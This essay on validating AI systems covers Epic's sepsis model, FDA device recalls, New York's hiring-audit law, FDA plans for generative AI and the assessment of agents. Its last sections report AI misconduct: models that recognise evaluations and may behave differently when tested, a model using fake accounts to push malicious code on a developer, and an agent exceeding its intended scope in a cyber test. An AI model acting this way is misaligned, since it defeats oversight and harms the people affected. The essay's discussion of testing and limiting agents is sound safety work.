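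### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

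Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert at scores of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
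| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and doctors were already treating many of the patients who had it. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team excluded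 scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

### What the second version showed

Epic released a new model in 2022. It addressed several of these criticisms and let each hospital system fine-tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had just switched. To compare them, the researchers set the alert threshold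 at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

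This time the developer's forecast was about right. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three test sites, and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. The new model also performed better than the old one at every site.

A hospital could learn little from a good AUC about how the model would work on its wards. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row of the table also matters. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without an available blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. If the model misses all of them, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, not 60%.

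The result also depends on what the tester counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version on another group of patients and found an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per individual prediction. A patient who stays ten days receives 960 scores. The share of correct alerts was 14.5% when counted by stay but about 4% when counted by prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Counting by stay suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while counting by prediction suits one that plans to page a nurse at every alert.

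### What the public can see about medical devices

Few AI medical devices have had this much outside scrutiny. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public documents for all 903 devices on the FDA's list of AI devices at the end of August 2024. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't always require testing on patients.

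| What the documents report | Devices |
|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 |
| That nobody carried out such a study | 218 |
| Nothing either way | 180 |

The study was not done for 218 devices. For another 180, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell whether it was. Of the 505 devices with a study, 145 had public information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups. The companies behind the others may have compared men with women and sent the FDA results that were never published, or they may never have made the comparison.

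Disclosure of who was in the test data seems to be improving from a very low base. The news site STAT found that only seven of the 161 AI products approved from 2012 to 2020 had published the racial make-up of their study populations, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*. A later review found that 3.6% of 692 devices reported race or ethnicity, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*. Of the 168 devices in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, all from 2024, 15.5% did. The reviewers did not all count in the same way, so the trend is rough. Hospitals also can't tell from the racial make-up of the test patients how well a device worked for each group.

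Research journals fill only part of the gap. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found 545 published validation studies of 252 radiology products. Of the studies, 392 described the patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 gave both subgroup sizes and subgroup results. Eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report subgroup results.

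### Are untested devices recalled more often?

If testing before sale predicts performance, devices with no reported test should have more problems in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 79 of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

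A follow-up gave a weaker result. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued, 43 of which had been recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Not carried out | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Documents don't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

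The raw recall rates differ by a factor of three. But after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, devices whose documents didn't mention a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices whose documents did, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. That interval is compatible with no difference, although the paper's conclusion presents the association without this caution.

Hardware is one reason for doubt, because 29 of the 43 recalls involved devices that combine software with a physical machine, which can overheat or break even if the software reads scans well. On the other hand, the adjusted figure may be too low, because Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after sale, such as wrong outputs. If poor testing leads to wrong outputs, and those lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the study was looking for.

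Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because somebody first has to notice the fault. A device that misses 20% of cases in a few small clinics may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies' products may also have more users to notice faults.

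### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited every year for bias by sex and race. For each group, an independent auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. ETSI calculated a similar ratio for women in the census data. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The employer only has to publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses such a tool.

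Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Suppose two companies buy the same CV-scoring software. One rejects everybody who scores below 60, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score a weight of 30% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't need one, even though the software would give an applicant the same score at both companies. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers fall outside the law as long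 as human managers play the predominant role. Each employer judges this for itself, nobody outside can check, and a manager who nearly always follows the score may sincerely believe that the decision is their own.

An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't apply, be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system stays in the high-risk category even with a human reviewer, which avoids part of this problem.

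Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that the researchers suspect employers post favourable audits and withhold the rest, because nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

A larger study complicates that suspicion. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Most individual ratios could still be 0.8 or higher, because one audit can contain a dozen or more. But many employers published a result that could embarrass them.

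The audits were often poor forecasts of what an employer's tool would do. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may contain few or none of the employer's own applicants. Some auditors who lacked real data tested the tool on randomly generated scores. And 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and it also rejects 25 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 25 were women, the ratio would be 0.72. When Gerchick and colleagues made worst-case assumptions like this one, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

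The city did little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies. The city's enforcement agency had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. It also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

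The law does not yet make it possible to tell whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly than unaudited ones, because nobody knows which employers use unaudited tools.

### Why forecasts and results differ

Developers tend to offer a change in the patients as their first explanation, and there is some evidence for it. The University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even correct alerts can overwhelm an understaffed ward.

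For Epic's first model, the poor test is the better-documented cause, but it can't be the only one. When Wong and colleagues ran the model on the patients in their 2026 study, using a single definition of sepsis, its AUC ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another, which is higher than any figure Epic had claimed for it. The same software could have performed badly or decently at a hospital, depending on its patients and how its staff worked.

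The effects of a hospital's working practices are hard to separate from those of its patient mix. A hospital that draws blood within minutes gives the second version more data than one where patients wait an hour. The University of Michigan and Oregon sites, both specialist centres with complex patients, had lower AUCs, but more of their cases also began on the wards, where sepsis is harder to predict.

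Selective reporting matters most where there is nothing to compare. It may explain some of New York's missing audits and some of the lack of published information about medical devices, but no one can measure how much without seeing the unpublished results.

### Validating a system at each site

Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the system on its own patients before acting on its output, and the spread of alert thresholds from 14 to 37 is a strong reason to do so. A hospital can run the model in shadow mode, have doctors confirm the cases from patients' records, choose a threshold, and count how many alerts a nurse would receive per shift.

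An older project shows that performance in use can come close to what was planned. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an alert that a hospital team built after an earlier tool produced too many false positives and staff stopped paying attention. The team set targets in advance of detecting 80% of cases and raising false alarms for no more than about 7.2% of other patients. In use, the alert detected 76% of cases, a much smaller shortfall than at Michigan, and stayed below the limit for false alarms.

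Local validation has limits. All four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned the model to their own patients, and its accuracy still varied widely, so tuning does not make sepsis easy to predict in patients for whom it is hard to predict. Small hospitals may also have too few cases. Michigan saw 1,345 cases of sepsis in four months, but a hospital with ten a month would need about three years to measure a detection rate of 60% to within five percentage points. By then, Epic may have replaced the model. Several small hospitals could pool their data, but only if their patients and routines are alike, which they would need to check.

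### Monitoring after deployment

A local test also goes out of date, so somebody has to keep measuring. The number of alerts is the easiest thing to watch, because a hospital can count them every day without knowing who turned out to be ill. A sudden rise, like the one Michigan's nurses noticed in 2020, is a good reason to investigate. But a model can produce the usual number of alerts while a growing share of them are for the wrong patients.

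To detect that, the hospital needs to know which alerts were right, but the alerts can change which patients are counted as having sepsis. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 13 of whom would have met the definition anyway. If the alerts prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics for ten more whose organs are failing for some other reason, 23 will count as having sepsis, and the model will look almost twice as accurate as it is. The model can also look less accurate than it is, because an early alert that leads to treatment in time to prevent sepsis will look like a false alarm.

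Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new model, which suggests that the switch caused little distortion. But their hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts, so this comparison could not detect distortion common to both models. They write that the problem has no standard solution. A hospital could withhold alerts for a random selection of patients and compare the two groups, but many would consider that unethical once staff rely on the alerts. Doctors could instead judge a random sample of records without seeing the alerts, which is more acceptable but slower.

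Regulators' monitoring depends largely on people reporting problems. Ren and colleagues searched US adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both had been recalled, so such reports are worth taking seriously. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, so a regulator that waited for these reports would have had no warning about those 22.

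### What would settle the question?

None of this evidence shows that assessing a system makes its later use safer. Companies that test their products carefully may also write better software and train their customers better, so their devices could have fewer recalls even if the testing had no effect.

A randomised trial could separate the two. Researchers would recruit several dozen hospitals that were about to buy similar software and randomly assign half of them to carry out a full assessment first, with the power to reject the product, change the threshold or restrict its use. The other half would buy as usual. Doctors who didn't know each hospital's group would then count missed cases, unnecessary treatment and deaths over the next year or two.

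The comparison would have to include every hospital, even those that bought nothing because of their assessment. Keeping bad software out may be the most valuable thing an assessment does, and a study of only the software in use would miss that benefit. It would also miss the harm done by rejecting a product that would have saved lives. To find out how often that happens, the hospitals could run rejected products in shadow mode and see whether the products perform as badly as the assessors expected.

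The research on Epic's model, FDA-listed devices and New York's law includes no trial of this kind. The two recall studies come closest, but they only observe what happened to devices whose makers had chosen whether to test them. Windecker and colleagues found 12 randomised trials of individual products among the 505 devices with a clinical study. But such a trial tests whether one product helps patients, so a good result would not show that the assessment beforehand had made any difference.

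## Can a general-purpose model or agent be assessed this way?

Epic's sepsis model does one job for one kind of patient. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any task a user gives it. It has no single intended use for an assessor to test, but the assessor can usually test an application that a company has built on it. An agent, which carries out a task in many steps by operating other software, is harder to assess, but limits on what it can do make the assessment manageable.

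### No single target population

Suppose a language model writes 98% of patient letters correctly but answers only 80% of questions about drug doses correctly. If 90% of a clinic's requests are for letters and the rest are about doses, the model will be right 96% of the time. At a clinic where 70% of requests are about doses and the rest are for letters, it will be right 85% of the time. The X-ray company could reweight its test results to match real use, but the language model's developer can't, because every customer has a different mix of requests. A score on a public benchmark also depends on a mix of requests, which the benchmark's designers chose.

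The developer may also keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether test questions leaked into it or groups are missing from it. The developer may not know what people use the model for, either. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using one for mental health. The FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots, so a person who asks one for therapy may be using it for a purpose nobody has assessed.

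### Assessing the application

The usual answer is to assess the product a company builds on the model. Suppose a company rents a language model from its developer and sells hospitals a tool that summarises radiology reports. The company writes the model's hidden instructions, chooses which documents it receives and filters its output. It can therefore state an intended use: the tool summarises one report at a time for the doctor who ordered the scan, gives no advice, and leaves out or invents a serious finding in at most one report in 1,000.

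The FDA is considering the same approach for medical devices. It would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", not just the underlying model (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The errors to look for also depend on the application. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of a device that summarises a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed.

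A report has no single correct summary, so the assessor could ask doctors to list the serious findings in each report beforehand and then check whether the summary includes them. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 reports summarised without an error. At two minutes each, checking the summaries alone would take 100 hours. Summarising 300 reports ten times each would show how much summaries of the same report vary, but would not count as 3,000 independent trials.

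This approach works less well when the fault lies in the rented model. Suppose the hospital buys a second tool to catch findings that the summariser leaves out. If both companies rent the same model, the second tool may miss the same findings. An assessor who examines each product separately won't notice this, so the hospital should ask both companies which model they use and test the two tools together.

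The model can also change after the test, because a developer may update a hosted model without changing its name. The company can ask for a dated version that stays fixed, and for notice before the developer withdraws it. It can also rerun a stored set of reports every night. Suppose that in a rerun of 300 reports, eight summaries that used to include every serious finding no longer do, and two that used to miss at least one now include them all. If the model were no better or worse overall, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. A small nightly test will therefore catch a large decline but can easily miss a modest one.

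Open-ended requests leave a system without a clear target population. A tool that receives only radiology reports has one, but a chatbot on a hospital's website will get questions about bills, dosages and chest pain. The hospital can limit the chatbot to booking appointments and test whether it refuses other requests. Those tests have to include whole conversations, because a chatbot may refuse a question about chest pain at first and answer it after the patient has asked three more times.

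### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. The FDA's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

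The agency would grade the risk of each function on two axes. One is the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. The other is how independently the device acts, for which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels. The first two examples below come from Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the other two are invented:

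| Level | Example | Who could stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | Gives a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke | The person who decides what to do about the score |
| Action-directing | Tells a patient to seek emergency care | The patient, who may not know enough to disagree |
| Action-taking with supervision | Prepares an order for a scan, which a doctor approves | The doctor, if there is time to check |
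| Fully autonomous | Orders the scan | Nobody, until the scan is booked |

The axes resemble the model influence and decision consequence in the FDA's guidance for drug companies. Lenz compares them to the two factors in ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which are the probability of harm and its severity. But independence is only part of the probability:

probability of harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody stops it

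Suppose a supervised device makes an error in 5% of cases and the supervising doctor catches 40% of those errors. Three patients in 100 are still exposed to an error. A fully autonomous device that makes an error in 1% of cases exposes only one in 100, even though it is two levels of independence above a device that only directs action. Supervision should lower a device's rating only as far as the supervisor's record of catching errors justifies. Evaluators can measure that record by planting errors and counting how many the supervisor catches.

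The FDA also asks about circumstances that could raise the risk. A patient may be less able than a doctor to judge an answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist. A conversation can begin with general information and gradually shift to telling the user what to do. A tool that decides who needs urgent care can send people to hospital unnecessarily or tell people who need urgent care to stay at home.

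### Testing a device like a doctor

Testers of ordinary software check its outputs on a representative sample of inputs. The FDA thinks generative AI may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this method, so it is considering a competence assessment modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice.

The exam would be *benchmarking*, which means running the finished device on standard tests of clinical knowledge, reasoning, safety and communication. An agent would also have to show that it can plan and carry out a task in several steps. *Clinical confirmation* would then show whether the device works with real patients and staff. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five methods in increasing order of rigour:

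- running the device on past cases
- shadow deployment, another name for shadow mode
- conversations with standardised patients, who are usually actors playing a set role
- judgement of its outputs by clinicians
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start

A high exam score is weaker evidence about untested tasks for a language model than for a doctor. An exam can cover only a little of what a doctor needs to know, but examiners know from long experience what else a doctor who passes can usually do. A doctor who can explain how to treat pneumonia, for example, will almost certainly notice that a patient's record belongs to someone else. A language model might explain the treatment correctly and still fail to notice that the record is the wrong one. Its score may also be high because the exam questions were in its training text.

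For this reason I find the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) position persuasive, though it represents the companies whose products would be tested. The Chamber objects to broad claims of "competency" and wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, under the conditions of the intended use. The assessor would then report where the device is reliable and where it isn't. For the summariser, that means testing it on radiology reports from the hospital's own scanners, whatever the model scored on a medical licensing exam.

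### What the comments said

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but says they give companies no consistent basis for placing a device. It asks for clear criteria and worked examples, and warns that companies may design around the boundaries if a small difference in rating brings much heavier duties. It also opposes treating every patient-facing device as riskier, because a tool that collects points to discuss at the next appointment differs from one that recommends changing a dose today.

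Lenz, a device regulation expert, sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more serious objection is that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should work out its pass marks when the device's outputs vary and the device keeps changing. She thinks this question should arguably come before the discussion of risk and testing. For the summariser's limit of one error in 1,000 reports, for example, the company first has to define a "serious finding".

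Probably the most contested question the FDA asks is whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she was particularly happy with the focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose. Lenz says the FDA has offered a similar trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The trade makes sense where errors are found quickly and do little harm. It would be a poor one for a tool that leaves tumours out of summaries, because the omission might not be noticed for a year or two.

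Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Such oversight would cover people who use a chatbot as a therapist, but it would mean regulating a product for a use its provider doesn't state.

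The FDA also raises the possibility of a master file, in which a model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates. A device company could then refer to the file in its own application. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any device, and each company would still have to show its own device was safe and effective. A master file could help the FDA judge the summariser, but it wouldn't necessarily help the hospital or even the company that sells the tool.

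### Recruitment with a rented model

European companies already lack this information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Italian researchers and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. The questions concern an imagined system that uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

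For a sample of the questions, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* gives examples of evidence and marks what requires an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, the bank sees only inputs and outputs. The division looks roughly like this:

| Question | With a closed model | What an open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Do the test CVs resemble those of real applicants? | The bank can answer by comparing them with its own applicants' CVs | Nothing |
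| Do scores differ unfairly between groups? | The bank can answer by scoring matched CVs | Results on more benchmarks |
| Which parts of a CV affect the score? | Partly, by removing one part and scoring the CV again | Measurements of each part's influence inside the model |
| How does the system compute the score? | Hardly, beyond the developer's summary and the bank's own instructions | A record of intermediate steps |
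| Could a supplier's fault or update change the scores? | Partly, by watching for unusual outputs and having a fallback | Tests of a new version before the bank adopts it |

The bank can test for bias without seeing the model's parameters by submitting matched CVs. Suppose it submits 400 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. For 24 of them, only one version is shortlisted, the man's in 18 cases and the woman's in six. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the bank has good evidence of bias. Some results might change on any second run, so the bank should also submit identical CVs twice for comparison.

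This method doesn't show the bank why the name matters, or whether the same thing happens with traits it didn't test. The bank also needs reasons because the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, and telling an applicant only that the model scored them 61 won't satisfy them. An open model helps only partly, because its parameters don't reveal the reason either.

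The law limits what the bank receives. The developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it a high-level description of the model, how it was developed and where the data came from. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the fuller file, which includes the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard documentation form but largely keeps to this division. Yet the bank, as the company building the recruitment system, must show that the whole system meets the high-risk requirements.

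Article 25(4) of the Act requires the two companies to close the gap with a written agreement on information and technical access. The AI Office may publish model terms for such agreements, but it had not done so when the researchers wrote. A small recruitment firm has little power to demand more than a large developer offers, but it can choose a different model. It should also treat any question it can't answer as a finding. For example, if the firm can't find out whether the model will change next month, it shouldn't rely on an earlier bias test.

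The toolkit is untested because the researchers leave user studies to later work. A firm could answer all 488 questions and still have a bad system, because a question such as "how did you choose the evaluation metrics?" has no wrong answer. To use the questions as a test, the firm would have to add pass marks.

### Models that recognise tests

Every test of the X-ray software relies on the software treating a test image like any other image. That assumption is less safe for the newest language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

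This is a failure of representativeness, like a test set with too few portable X-rays. The trait that differs between test and use is whether the situation looks like a test to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in ten of the 960 test runs in which it suspects a test and in two of the other 40. Its overall rate is 1.2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, reweighting gives:

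0.10 × 1.04% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.6%

The true rate in use could therefore be almost four times the test result. But the 5% comes from only 40 runs, and its confidence interval is 1.4% to 16.5%. As a model recognises more of its tests, the remaining runs become too few to give a reliable estimate. Those runs may also differ in other ways, such as having simpler tasks. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

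From 2009, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by selling diesel cars whose software detected a laboratory test and cut emissions only then. Engineers had programmed the cars to do that, but a language model can learn from its training to recognize the signs of a test without anyone intending it.

The 96% doesn't show that the model's suspicion changed its behaviour. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and if it suspected a test just as often in real use, there would be no reason for reweighting. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting differently because of it. Anthropic had examined the model's internal states and judged that suspicion of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains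 that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

A model that suspects a test could be more careful, or less careful because it assumes that nobody real is affected. A 2026 AISI cybersecurity test shows how hard it is to tell which is happening. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when AISI replayed the situation, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognized the test.

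An assessor can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real work. The summariser could run in shadow mode on the hospital's incoming reports. For rarer situations, the assessor can take a recorded task, change only the details that suggest a test, such as an invented company name, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The assessor should report results separately for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. The model's behaviour in use still needs checking, and AISI warns that this is also getting harder because several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

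### Writing an intended use for an agent

Agents need a different kind of statement. Nobody can write an operational design domain that lists every web page or message an agent might meet, but the provider can list what the agent is able to do. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to book follow-up scans:

| Part of the statement | Entry for the booking agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Book the scan that a radiologist has requested | Include requests for something else, such as a prescription |
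| Permissions | Read requests; read and write to the scan calendar; no email, web access or medical notes | Attempt each forbidden action from the agent's account |
| Action limits | One booking per request, at most 60 an hour, and no cancelling other patients' scans | Fill the calendar so that cancelling someone is the easiest solution |
| Approval | A clerk confirms any scan later than the radiologist's deadline | Plant late bookings and count how many the clerk catches |
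| Task log | Every action, blocked attempt and approval, with the request that led to it | Reconstruct a sample of finished tasks |

Permissions and limits let an assessor work out the most harm an agent could do without predicting every situation. If the agent is limited to 60 bookings an hour and a clerk checks the calendar every two hours, it can make at most 120 wrong bookings before anyone looks. This maximum is the same whether the errors come from an odd request, a model update, or an agent that behaved better in testing because it detected the test.

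Limits cap what an agent can do only if software outside the agent enforces them. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the agent went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

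An agent that stays within its permissions can still do its job badly, so the hospital also has to test complete tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with unrelated errors, will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time. It may correct some of its mistakes, which is another reason to judge the finished booking instead of the separate steps. Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. For example, an agent that can read medical notes and write to a calendar that all staff can see could reveal a diagnosis without exceeding either permission.

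The task log serves the same purpose as the car's check that it is still within its domain. If the log shows blocked attempts to open medical notes, either the agent is straying from its task or the task needs information the hospital forgot to provide. The hospital should find out which before someone widens the permissions to stop the errors. The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

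This method provides little assurance when an agent has very broad permissions. A personal assistant that can read all of someone's email, browse the web and spend from their bank account could do almost anything its owner could do online, and no test could cover that range. The provider can make the assistant easier to assess by limiting its permissions until the worst case is tolerable, for example by giving it a separate mailbox and a payment card with a £100 limit.
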